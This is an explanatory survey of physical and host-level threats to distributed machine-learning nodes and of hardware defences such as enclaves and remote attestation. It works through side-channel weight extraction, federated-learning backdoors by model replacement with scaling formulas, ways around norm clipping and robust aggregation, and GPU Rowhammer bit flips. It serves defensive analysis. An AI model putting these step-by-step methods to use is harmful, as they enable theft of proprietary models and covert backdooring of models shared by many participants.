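# Hardware attestation and secure enclaves against physical tampering with distributed learning nodes

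## Learning nodes, the people who hold them and the hardware defences

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model fits a body of data. Developers spread training over many machines, or nodes, because large models need more computation than one machine can supply and because some data sits on devices whose owners will not hand it over. A node may be a phone, a camera on a pole, a rack of graphics processors (GPUs), or an aggregator, the server that combines what the other machines have learned. A node's holder is anyone who has physical possession of it, whether owner, technician or thief. Unlike a remote hacker, a holder can open the case, clip probes to the circuit board or change the supply voltage. Chip makers offer two linked defences, isolated computation inside the processor and signed proof of which code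 runs there. How useful these defences are depends on what the node contains and what its holder can do to it.

### Three ways to divide the work

Federated learning leaves the data where it arises. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, gave the method its name at Google and laid it out in rounds. A server picks a random fraction of the devices and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Each device makes some passes of gradient descent over its own data, nudging every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, and returns the result. The server then averages. If all $K$ devices take part, and device $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ training examples, the new parameters are

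$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

where $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is what device $k$ arrived at after starting from $w_t$. A device with twice the examples gets twice the weight. It makes no difference whether the device sends $w_{t+1}^{k}$ or only the change from $w_t$, since the server knows $w_t$ already; that change, or a gradient that does the same job, is the node's update. So a federated node holds the entire model plus a private data set, and sends out updates but never the data.

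(The formula takes a good deal on trust. The server never sees the data, so it has only the device's word for both $n_k$ and $w_{t+1}^{k}$. McMahan and colleagues knew that clients might send corrupted updates and put the problem outside the scope of their paper.)

Data-parallel training uses nearly the same arithmetic to gain speed. Every node has a full copy of the model, the operator divides the data among the nodes, and the nodes combine their gradients after each step so that the copies stay identical. *Sailor* (2025) describes this as the standard arrangement for GPU clusters. Exchanging gradients at every step takes too long over the internet, so nodes there train alone for several steps between exchanges. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of this kind, open to anyone, that trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments).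 In each round, participants took 30 steps alone, each using at least eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, and then sent the change in their parameters, compressed more than 146-fold. Every participant therefore had the whole model in every round. This did not compromise secrecy because Lidin and colleagues released the model openly, but a company that trained a proprietary model this way would be giving each participant a copy.

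Pipeline-parallel training splits the model across nodes, each holding one stage, a run of consecutive layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's outputs, called activations, as input. Activations pass forward from stage to stage until the last one computes the error, and gradients with respect to those activations pass back. The gradients for a stage's own parameters stay on the node that holds the stage. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model this way for 40 days on 330 contributed nodes, mostly consumer GPUs. The model had seven stages, many nodes held copies of each, and the copies of a stage averaged their parameters from time to time.

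No node in *Agora* ever held more than one stage of the model. This offers real protection, but only if the holders don't pool their stages, since seven of them, one per stage, could assemble the whole model. Avraham and colleagues point to a further technique meant to make the parameters on a node useless to anyone who extracts them. However, a pipeline is more vulnerable to incorrect results. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026) note in *SENTINEL* that a false activation goes straight into the next node's computation instead of into an average, and that the damage may become visible only several stages later, where an honest node gets the blame.

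Large data-centre runs combine these methods. They also split single layers across GPUs (tensor parallelism), but this creates so much traffic between the GPUs that it is normally done within one server, and so with one holder.

### What there is to steal or spoil

The model's parameters are the obvious target. Oualha (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, lists them as possible intellectual property, and *Modular Federated Learning* (2025) notes that people might steal devices to get the models inside. Oesch, Weber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* that an attacker with the parameters can also take their time working out inputs that fool the model, then use them on every other device that runs it.

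Local data is at risk both on the node and in the update it sends. McMahan and colleagues showed that, for a simple model that represents text as a list of the words it contains, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal exactly which words the user typed. Denser networks leak less directly, but an attacker can start from random dummy data and adjust it until it produces the same gradient as the real data did. Oualha explains that the dummy data then resembles the real data. The aggregator is therefore a target for data theft even though it stores no local data.

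Keys may be the worst thing for a node to lose. A node has keys that decrypt the model and keys that identify it to the aggregator. Some processors also keep the attestation key, which signs the proof of what the machine is running, in main memory. Anyone who extracts the attestation key can forge that proof, and Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that this applies to two Intel designs.

The holder can also attack the correctness of the updates by making the node contribute something other than honest training. This doesn't require extracting anything from the machine. Oesch and colleagues treat secrecy and correctness as independent goals, and a defence can easily provide one without the other.

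### Five levels of attacker

Oesch and colleagues, who work at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, sort attackers into four profiles, from someone who can only send queries to someone with a laboratory. Their profile for a captured device puts measuring its power consumption together with injecting faults into it. It helps to separate listening from interfering, because the makers of protected processors do, and that gives five levels:

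1. Remote software. The attacker never touches the machine and comes in over the network, or as another customer on shared hardware. In 2021 intruders reached 150,000 live cameras of the security company Verkada, which ran AI models on board, because the company had neglected such basics as unique, complex passwords.
2. Control of the host. The attacker commands the operating system, the firmware and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines).
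3. Passive physical. The attacker has the machine and listens: reads out the memory chips, records traffic between processor and memory, or measures power draw and radio emissions.
4. Active physical. The attacker interferes with the running machine, by altering signals on the memory bus or by disturbing the voltage for an instant so that the processor makes a useful mistake.
5. Invasive. The attacker opens the chip's package. Shining a laser on the exposed silicon needs far cheaper equipment than full invasive work, according to the University of Cambridge's *Semi-Invasive Attacks*; at the expensive end are microscopic probes and the ion-beam milling that *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) describes.

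Attacks that leave the package closed leave no trace on the chip (Tehranipoor, 2018, *Physical Attacks and Tamper Resistance*), so a defender who gets a node back may be unable to tell whether anyone has eavesdropped on it.

The levels do not form a strict order. The CLKSCREW and Plundervolt attacks used the processor's own power-management controls to cause faults, so an attacker who controlled the host could achieve an effect that usually takes physical tampering. Possessing a phone, meanwhile, does not by itself give someone control of the protected code inside it.

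Sources differ on which physical attacks protected processors should withstand. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), an industry document, includes reading out cold memory and monitoring the bus, but leaves out chip scraping and electron microscopes. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) reports that Intel and AMD both exclude active use of an interposer, a small circuit that sits between processor and memory, even though researchers have mounted such attacks for under $1,000. Distinguishing between listening and interfering does not help much, because both can begin with somebody inserting a board into the memory slot. Two interposer attacks disclosed by researchers in 2025 start this way, though TEE.fail records encrypted traffic and Battering RAM redirects memory addresses. *Tessera* (2026), a design for edge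 devices, counts interposers and replayed memory as threats but excludes voltage glitches and its encryption engine's emissions.

A buyer learns very little from a bare claim that a product "resists physical attack". Oesch and colleagues want such claims to specify how many measurements, how much time and equipment, and how many captured devices the attacker is assumed to have.

### Four holders

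A phone owner has full possession of the node and unlimited time to tamper with it. Since the data already belongs to the owner, the risks are that the owner steals the shared model or poisons the updates, and control of the host is often enough to do both. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019) describes Google's production system, in which phones take part anonymously. Poisoning is harder to prevent there because Google cannot exclude people by account. Google instead used Android's remote attestation to admit only genuine devices and apps, and expected this to give "some protection" against poisoned updates. If a phone is stolen, the data also needs protection, because it belongs to someone other than the holder.

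An attacker who captures a field sensor from a drone, a farm or a power grid can take it to a laboratory and try attacks up to and including invasive ones, unobserved. If all the devices in a fleet run the same model or share credentials, a successful extraction from one helps the attacker prepare attacks on the others.

A technician in a data centre may work near the most valuable nodes, the aggregators and the GPU servers. MITRE's *Continuous Remote Attestation Framework* (2026), a draft from the US research organisation, lists a malicious insider at the cloud provider as an adversary to plan for. Such an insider may well control the host, but physical tampering would require fitting something into a machine in a guarded building. Rezabek and colleagues are willing to trust the provider not to attack the hardware, because the damage to its reputation from attacking its own customers would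 outweigh any gain. That argument is sound for the company but weaker for a bribed employee, whose gains and losses are not the company's.

The volunteer who lends a GPU server owns it, keeps it at home or in rented space, and often gets paid. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a network whose providers are anonymous and unverified by design. All five levels are open to such a person in principle. Payment adds a motive that the other three lack, since a provider who can fake the work saves the cost of doing it.

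### The hardware defences

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is hardware that runs code in isolation from the rest of the machine and can prove which code it runs. The Confidential Computing Consortium defines it by three assurances: outsiders cannot view data in use, alter that data, or alter the code. Outsiders include the operating system, the administrators and the owner of the machine. Processors provide these assurances by controlling access to parts of memory and, in many designs, encrypting them. The definition does not cover availability.

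An enclave is one protected program inside a TEE. On recent servers it is usually an entire virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, as in Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs can extend the protection to work on the GPU. TEEs on small devices usually have little secure memory, so most designs put only part of a model inside and leave the other layers exposed.

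A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint, of the software loaded into the machine or enclave. Any change to the software changes the hash. The developer computes the expected hash in advance and compares it with the measurement. A match establishes that the software is the approved version, but not that the approved version is free of flaws. If it contained a backdoor, the hashes would still match.

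Remote attestation lets a distant party, the verifier, check a measurement before trusting a machine. The verifier sends a fresh random challenge, and trusted hardware on the node signs the measurement and the challenge together to produce a quote. The verifier then checks the signature (through a chain of certificates that leads back to the chip maker), the measurement, and that the quote contains its own challenge, which prevents anyone from passing off an old quote as new. Attestation is mainly used to control access. In the network that Patidar and colleagues describe, each volunteer receives a virtual machine on an encrypted disk, and a key service releases the disk key only after the quote passes.

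### The holder as operator and adversary

Classic security models trust the owner of a machine. In distributed training that assumption often fails, and the person the defence must resist also keeps the machine running. Encrypting the disk and the network does not solve this because, as Patidar and colleagues note, data must at some point be unencrypted for the processor to compute on it. The developer cannot shut the holder out either, because somebody has to supply power, replace broken parts, install firmware and restart the node after a crash. With a phone or a sensor, the holder also supplies the data. These tasks let the holder restart an enclave from an old saved state, feed invented data to a genuine enclave, or cut the power.

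Guarding the building helps only if the guard and the adversary are different people. Sakurai observes that no one can fit an interposer to a machine they cannot reach, which makes a well-run data centre a fairly good place for an enclave. Volunteers, however, hold their own machines, and $1,000 is a small expense for them compared with the price of eight B200 GPUs. Rezabek and colleagues stress that an ordinary quote certifies what code is running but not where, so the verifier cannot use it to tell a guarded data centre from a volunteer's machine.

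France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, concludes that confidential computing, meaning work in attested TEEs, is not enough on its own to secure a whole system. The Consortium never promised that it would be. Its stated aim is to make an attack by the machine's owner not worth the trouble, which depends on what the node holds. One stage of a seven-stage model may well not be worth an afternoon's work with an interposer, but a company's complete unreleased model probably is.

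## Reading model parameters out of a captured device

The holder of an ordinary federated client already has the model, because the server sends it every round. The training code keeps the parameters in memory as plain numbers, so anyone who controls the host can copy them. A volunteer in a data-parallel run can do the same. Harder methods are worth the trouble only when something blocks direct reading: the device is locked and belongs to someone else, only the chip itself can decrypt the storage, or the computation runs in an enclave (which has attacks of its own). Storing the parameters in an unencrypted file is therefore a more pressing risk than electromagnetic probing.

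### Copying the files

Many model parameters are stored in unencrypted files. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files and fragments from six publicly downloadable Apple system images and two devices, and found learned parameters in plaintext in 368. For compiled models, they used a statistical test of whether a sample of the bytes decoded to plausible floating-point numbers. A stricter test lowers the count of exposed weight files from 281 to 238. These are small models for jobs such as filtering text messages, and Apple may not think them worth hiding.

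*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes a study that obtained 16,500 models from more than 200,000 Android apps. The study also tried to read models from running memory and through side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power draw. These methods could work on the test bench but often failed on real apps.

Encrypting the file often fails too, since the app must decrypt it. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that 41% of machine-learning apps did nothing to protect their models, and that models could still be extracted from 66% of the apps that did. An attacker may not need the parameters as a file. The tool DeMistify uses an app's own code to run the model for the attacker, and it succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps.

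### Tapping memory and the bus

On a GPU server, the parameters travel from the main processor's memory to the GPU over a link called PCIe, then stay in the GPU's own memory. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, note that this traffic is unencrypted without confidential computing. *Hermes Attack* (2020) considered a machine with a well-protected processor and GPU, and an attacker using a bus analyser on the link between them. According to Jain and colleagues, the attacker could rebuild a model without any loss and without touching the software.

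When a server only answers queries, the parameters cross the link once, at start-up. An intruder with ten minutes in the building would have difficulty capturing them, but someone who holds the machine can restart it to repeat the transfer.

Raw bytes from a bus or a memory chip come without labels, but Jain and colleagues explain that an attacker can still work out the layer boundaries and shapes, because common frameworks such as PyTorch place the parameters in large contiguous blocks in the order in which they load them. Their defence scatters and shuffles the blocks, which they say is meant to make the attack harder. It does not protect against someone who controls the host, because the host keeps track of where each block is. Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts the PCIe traffic but protects the GPU's memory only by controlling access, so the parameters there remain in plaintext for anyone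 able to probe the memory physically.

Jain and colleagues leave training out of their analysis, arguing that parameters change constantly during training and that the clusters are tightly managed. They have a company's own data centre in mind, and the second reason fails when volunteers supply the machines. The first is not very reassuring in either setting, because a snapshot from late in training is a working model and the last snapshot is the finished model.

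Even when the contents of a device's traffic are unreadable, an eavesdropper can learn about the model from the traffic pattern. *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints* (2019) lists what can be observed: the sizes of copies over PCIe, the timing of each operation, and the sequence of reads and writes to GPU memory. From these the attacker infers the model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers). This does not reveal the weights (the parameters that multiply a layer's inputs), but the attacks on weights described below all start from a known architecture.

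### Guessing one weight at a time

A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the bits it is handling. Correlation power analysis uses this variation to read secrets, and the mathematics is the same whether the attacker measures power or emissions. The attacker records many traces, each a measurement of the chip during one run of the model on a different known input.

The method depends on the fact that a processor can't compute a layer in one go. It multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to a running total:

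$$s_j = s_{j-1} + w_j x_j$$

If the attacker knows the inputs and has already recovered the earlier weights, then $w_j$ is the only unknown in this line. The attacker tries every plausible value $g$ in turn. For each one, they compute what $s_j$ would have been in each run $i$, and predict the leakage $h_i(g)$. A common prediction is the Hamming weight, the number of ones in the binary form of $s_j$. Another is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that flip when $s_j$ overwrites $s_{j-1}$. The attacker then compares the predictions with $t_i$, the measurement at the moment when the chip handled that sum:

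$$\rho(g) = \frac{\sum_i \left(h_i(g)-\bar h(g)\right)\left(t_i-\bar t\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_i \left(h_i(g)-\bar h(g)\right)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i \left(t_i-\bar t\right)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages over all runs. The correlation coefficient $\rho$ is 1 when predictions and measurements increase together in a perfectly linear way and near 0 when they are unrelated. The attacker keeps the guess with the highest $\rho$ and moves on to the next weight.

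Suppose the secret weight is 3, it is the first in its sum, and the attacker feeds in 1, 5, 7 and 11. For the input 5 the product is 15, or 1111 in binary, so a guess of 3 predicts a leakage of 4. With some invented and slightly noisy power readings, the comparison looks like this:

| | Input 1 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Input 11 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reading | 5.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 4.8 | |
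| Prediction if the weight is 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Prediction if the weight is 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | −0.31 |
| Prediction if the weight is 6 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.99 |
| Prediction if the weight is 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | −0.59 |

Four readings are enough to rule out 5 and 7. But 6 ties with 3, because doubling a binary number only adds a zero at the end, and more readings would not break the tie. Most models use floating-point numbers, which store a value as significant digits and an exponent. Doubling changes the exponent bits, which helps the attacker a little, but such similar candidates are still a problem in practice.

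Real traces are also much noisier than these because the chip is doing many other things at the same time, so the counts below run to thousands or millions.

### What the measurements have recovered

Correlation power analysis was developed to attack encryption chips, where the secret is a key of a few bytes. *CSI NN* (Lejla Batina and colleagues, 2019) applied it to small neural networks on microcontrollers. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023, presented at USENIX Security in 2025) extended it to GPUs. The researchers attacked two models of Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for cameras, drones and robots, by measuring electromagnetic emissions with the heatsink removed.

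They first studied an identical board loaded with weights they had chosen, to learn the order in which Nvidia's software adds up the products and when each sum leaks. On the older Jetson Nano, they then report extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of EfficientNet, an image classifier, using at most 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two. Each weight then took six minutes of computing, or about 40 days for all 9,564 on one machine. On the newer Orin Nano, which ran the model with 8-bit integer weights, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer, using at most 3 million traces and about a day of collection.

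The whole model has millions of parameters, and at six minutes each, one machine would need more than eleven years to extract a million of them. The work splits easily across machines, so an attacker with more money could finish sooner. Deeper layers of the 8-bit model are harder because the chip adds four products in a single instruction, so the attacker would have to guess four weights together, from about 4 billion combinations. Horvath and colleagues judged full extraction to be beyond their own resources but not those of a well-funded company or state. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to prevent physical access, but that doesn't protect the model when the user is the attacker.

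*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) recovered weights from fewer traces than BarraCUDA. It attacked Tensor Cores, the GPU units that do most of the matrix multiplication in current models. A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, and threads in a group often multiply the same weight by different inputs simultaneously. BarraCUDA predicted the leakage of one thread and treated the others as noise, whereas Kraken predicts the sum over all the threads that share the weight. With this change, it recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on an Orin Nano from about 100,000 traces on average, compared with roughly 300,000 for BarraCUDA's 8-bit weights. Combining three such sums recovered one weight from 10,000 traces. The attack required choosing the inputs and setting most of them to zero so that each sum depended on a single weight.

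The same paper also describes an experiment with an antenna placed 100 cm from an RTX 4090 graphics card, with a pane of glass in between. The card was running Llama 3.2 1B, a small open language model. Horvath and colleagues used 2 million traces to try to pick out one weight from 5,106 candidates, assuming they already knew seven neighbouring weights. The true value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in tests on three different matrices. This shows that information about weights reaches the antenna, but they say that exploiting it is "not yet practical". Without the seven known neighbours, the search for one weight could grow to about $2^{44}$ combinations. An attacker also can't feed arbitrary numbers into a language model, because every input first passes through a fixed table of word vectors.

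They point out that a thief may have to extract fewer parameters than it seems. Many developers adapt a public model with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. A thief who downloads the public model needs to extract only the additional parameters from the device.

Simpler chips require far fewer traces. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered a full 32-bit weight exactly from an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller in 99% of attempts with 171 traces, and in every attempt with 263 or more. They used a template attack, which learns the link between bits and power instead of assuming it. The attacker records what each Hamming weight looks like on a device with known weights, then finds the candidate that makes the new traces most likely. The learning took 50,000 traces. The true weight was about 1.43, and the first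 pass of the search returned six candidates: that value, its negative, and its half, quarter, eighth and sixteenth, much like the 3 and the 6 in the example above.

The result covers only one weight, though, the first of 67 in the network. Fillo and colleagues also learned the templates on the same board they later attacked. A thief would have to learn them on one device and attack another, and the researchers leave open how well the templates would transfer.

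When the weights are already public, the same kind of measurement can be used to target the user's data. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe to a Raspberry Pi 5 running Llama 3.2 1B. To choose each token, the model multiplies an internal vector by a matrix with one row for every token in its vocabulary. The researchers trained a neural network to estimate the vector from the emissions, then multiplied the estimate by the published matrix. For 50 sensitive words they had recorded in advance, this picked the right token out of 128,256 in 94.3% of cases. For words they had not recorded, the right token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases but never in the top five.

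Alhalawani and colleagues also rebuilt prompts from the estimated vector, and got the key word right in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. Every prompt was a request to say "hello" followed by one of the same 50 words, which is much easier to recover than a private conversation. The attack was also easier because the processor ran at a fixed speed and an electrical signal marked the start of each computation. It is still a concern for federated learning, because every participant has the model and could in principle use it against another participant's device. The researchers measured a model answering prompts, and did not test whether training leaks private data in the same way.

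### Why a whole network is much harder

None of these attacks recovered a complete trained model. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) argue in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that nobody has yet recovered one of realistic depth from an edge device, and that better probes alone won't change this. Three of the five people behind BarraCUDA co-wrote the paper, so the criticism comes partly from researchers who have built such an attack themselves.

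They gave the attacker an absurd advantage, simulating traces that contain the exact Hamming weight or distance of every sum and no noise whatever. Then they counted how many traces it took to rebuild a model as accurate as the original. For comparison they included AES, the standard encryption algorithm:

| Target | Layers | Weights | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key | 1 | 16 | under 10 |
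| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | more than 200,000 |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have nearly the same number of weights, so the gap between them can't be due to size and seems to be due to depth. Within VGG-11, 500 traces were enough for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The failed attempt on ResNet-18, a small model by current standards, cost over $5,000 in computing.

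Exact weights are hard to recover partly because of rounding. A slightly wrong weight gives almost the same sum as the right one, and the chip may round the difference away, whereas ciphers are designed so that a slightly wrong key gives a completely different result. In the 16-bit format that many models use, numbers between 8 and 16 are 1/128 apart. If the running total is 8, adding either 0.5 or 0.5005 gives exactly 8.5, so no measurement of the sum can distinguish them. Totals tend to grow as the chip adds more products, which makes the rounding coarser. Qaiss and colleagues found that late in a long sum, the true weight and its closest neighbour give the same result for nearly every input. Even 150,000 perfect traces did not recover every weight of the small classifier exactly.

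Depth adds a different problem. Correlation only works if the inputs to a layer vary, and a classifier's layers progressively throw information away, until thousands of different pictures have become a few kinds of answer. Many values deep in the network are simply zero. Qaiss and colleagues got much further with realistic images than with the random inputs used in earlier work. (A federated client comes with a supply of realistic inputs, namely its local data.)

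The attacker also has to compute the inputs to each layer from the layers already recovered. Without noise, early mistakes mostly don't compound from layer to layer. The rounding that hides the exact weight also hides small errors in it, and networks commonly replace negative values with zero, which removes more of them.

The attack is much less accurate with realistic noise. Qaiss and colleagues could not read the noise level of the BarraCUDA measurements directly, so they adjusted their simulation until it gave similar results. For this calibration, they followed BarraCUDA in using random weights and basing each guess on the true earlier weights instead of the recovered ones, both of which favour the attacker. They then tested the attack on a trained EfficientNet, basing each guess on the recovered weights, including any errors. From 12 million traces, the attack recovered 33.9% of the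 first-layer weights exactly, and 1.7% of those in the second layer.

This is strong evidence against reading BarraCUDA to mean that full extraction only takes enough resources, but it doesn't prove that model parameters are safe. The simulation covers one family of attacks on 16-bit floating-point numbers, and Qaiss and colleagues say that integer weights, which many small devices use, may be easier to extract. They also didn't test Kraken's method of adding up threads, which gets more information from each trace.

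### What part of a model is worth

A stolen model is usually useful even if it isn't an exact copy, unlike an encryption key, which must be correct in every bit. The trace counts in the table are for copies that perform as well as the original without matching it exactly. With 5,000 perfect traces, the copy of the small classifier was also as good as the original for designing adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that fool every device running the same model.

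The attacker can tell when extraction stalls partway because the best guess no longer stands out from the rest. The layers already recovered are still useful. Qaiss and colleagues kept them, reset the others and trained the resulting model on up to 50,000 labelled images. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer images they needed to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy, and the better their adversarial examples worked against the original. An attacker who holds a federated client's data but not its model could therefore need considerably fewer images to approximate that model.

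But all of this assumes noise-free traces. At realistic noise levels, a thief can currently recover perhaps a third of one layer, and the early layers of an image classifier are probably its least distinctive part. If the developer started from a public model, those layers may be close to ones anyone can download.

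## Disrupting training from a tampered node

A holder who can't copy the model out of a node may still be able to corrupt the model for everyone, because the aggregator mixes whatever update the node sends into the model that all the other participants then receive.

### Four kinds of disruption

An attacker can feed a node false inputs without altering the machine. For example, someone might park a mocked-up vehicle in front of a roadside camera, or a phone user might mislabel photographs. The node then runs the approved code correctly on misleading data. The aggregator receives an update of ordinary size from a genuine device and can compare it only with the updates from other nodes.

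Altering the training code changes how a node turns data into an update. *VerifiableFL* (Guo, Vaswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a participant who skips the step that removes personal information or trains on only part of the promised data to save money. The aggregator receives a well-formed update and can't tell from the numbers that a different program produced it. A quote taken at start-up would expose a program that the holder modified beforehand, but Guo and colleagues point out that it only proves that training began from a known state.

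A holder who alters the node's update doesn't need to train at all. The node can send any list of numbers of the right length, from random noise to values carefully calculated to push the model in a chosen direction. The aggregator receives only the list, though a big enough push is easy to notice.

Hardware faults change a stored value or skip an instruction while unmodified software is running, so the software's measurement stays correct. The aggregator may receive an update that is imperceptibly wrong or absurd. The update may contain a NaN ("not a number"), the floating-point code for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so a single NaN in a plain average makes that parameter NaN for every participant.

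Most of these attacks need no physical access to the machine. An attacker who controls the host can change labels, code or updates, while staging a scene for a sensor requires access to the place it monitors. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory, requires only permission to run an ordinary program. Clock glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers require someone at the machine. Voltage glitches do too, except on processors whose power controls an attacker can misuse through software.

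### Replacing the model with one update

Suppose $n$ clients with equal amounts of data each send an update $u_i$, the change from the current model $w_t$. The server adds the average, multiplied by a server rate $\eta$ that sets how far the model moves in a round:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i$$

Client 1 wants the result to be a target model $x$. Usually this is a backdoored model, which behaves normally except on inputs with some feature that the attacker chose. Sending $x - w_t$ would achieve little, because averaging divides it by $n$. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes the remedy, called model replacement, which is to multiply by the same factor in advance:

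$$u_1 = \frac{n}{\eta}\,(x - w_t)$$

Putting this into the server's formula gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + (x - w_t) + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i = x + \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=2}^{n} u_i$$

If the other updates roughly cancel, the last term is close to zero and the new model is $x$.

With $n = 100$ and $\eta = 1$, the multiplier is 100. Suppose a parameter is 0.20 and the attacker wants it to be 0.50. The attacker sends $100 \times 0.30 = 30$, the server divides by 100, and the parameter moves by 0.30. If the other 99 clients send changes that average 0.01, the parameter ends up at about 0.51 instead of 0.50, a difference that is unlikely to matter to the attacker.

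The attack assumes that honest clients' updates cancel out, which holds best late in training, when those clients have little left to change. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* accordingly finds that the attack works in any round but works better near the end. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) found that the honest updates did not cancel in its experiments, and tuned the multiplier between 1 and $n$.

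The attacker doesn't need the exact multiplier. In an experiment in *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020), one malicious client among ten tried to make a digit classifier label 4s as 7s. Multipliers below ten introduced the backdoor, but it became very effective only at ten or above. An attacker who doesn't know $n$ or $\eta$ can raise the multiplier each round and test the backdoor on the next model the server sends out.

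### Limiting the size of updates

A value of 30 stands out if honest clients are sending values around 0.01. Norm clipping makes use of this. The norm $\lVert u \rVert$ is the length of an update, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server chooses a limit $S$ and shrinks anything longer:

$$\tilde u_i = u_i \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{S}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

No client can now add an update longer than $S$ to the sum. After averaging, with $\eta = 1$, one client can shift the model by at most $S/n$ per round. With 100 clients and $S = 1$, that is 0.01. The attacker must push in the same direction for at least 100 rounds to reach a target at distance 1, and longer if honest updates pull the model back. If the server picks phones at random, it may never pick the attacker's phone 100 times. However, $k$ clients working together can shift the model by up to $kS/n$ per round,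 so a volunteer who enrols ten machines could cover the same distance in ten rounds.

Clipping limits the size of an update but not its direction. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) describes an attacker who trains the backdoor under a size constraint, so that the update stays within the limit even after the attacker multiplies it, and the server leaves it unchanged. The attack in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) flips the signs of a small proportion of the weights and adjusts the backdoor's trigger pattern to suit them, without explicitly scaling its updates. The server could lower the limit $S$, but setting it too low also slows down the honest clients.

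### Discarding updates that look wrong

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a few extreme updates can't drag far. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest values for each parameter and averages the rest. Krum looks at whole updates. If the server wants to withstand $f$ attackers, it gives each update the score

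$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ other updates closest to $u_i$. The server keeps the update with the lowest score, the one in the thick of the crowd, and ignores the rest.

Suppose that four clients send 0.7, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for some parameter. The fifth is either an attacker who sends 100, or an honest client with the only camera in a snowy region, whose data really does call for a change of 3.0:

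| Rule | Fifth client sends 100 | Fifth client sends 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 20.8 | 1.4 |
| Median | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Trimmed mean, dropping one from each end | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Krum, with $f = 1$ | 1.1 | 1.1 |

All three robust rules work perfectly against the attacker, but they also discard the snow data's contribution. This is a serious drawback because federated learning is used in large part to reach data that the other participants don't have. If the server loosens the rule enough to accept a value of 3.0, an attacker can send 3.0 too.

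*Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of filters that compare the angles between updates or test their accuracy on synthetic data. ("Byzantine" participants are those who may misbehave in any way.) These filters work well when all clients have similar data. When the data varies, they discard legitimate updates and can admit malicious ones that stay close to the majority. Robust rules also need most clients to be honest, which the server can't assume if anyone can enrol any number of nodes.

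### Flipping bits in GPU memory

GPU memory holds each bit as an electric charge, in closely spaced rows of cells. In a Rowhammer attack, the attacker repeatedly reads one row, which drains charge from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Memory chips have a defence that recharges the neighbours of frequently read rows, but attackers can overwhelm it by reading decoy rows as well.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, produced the first such flips on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 with the GDDR6 memory common on workstation cards. They needed only an ordinary program sharing the GPU with the victim. In the four banks of memory that they tested, they found eight bits they could flip. They then arranged for the weights of an image classifier to land on one of these bits and measured the accuracy after a single flip. The weights were in FP16, a 16-bit floating-point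 format, and each result is the worst of 50 placements:

| Model | Accuracy before | After a flip in the top exponent bit | After a flip in the lowest mantissa bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
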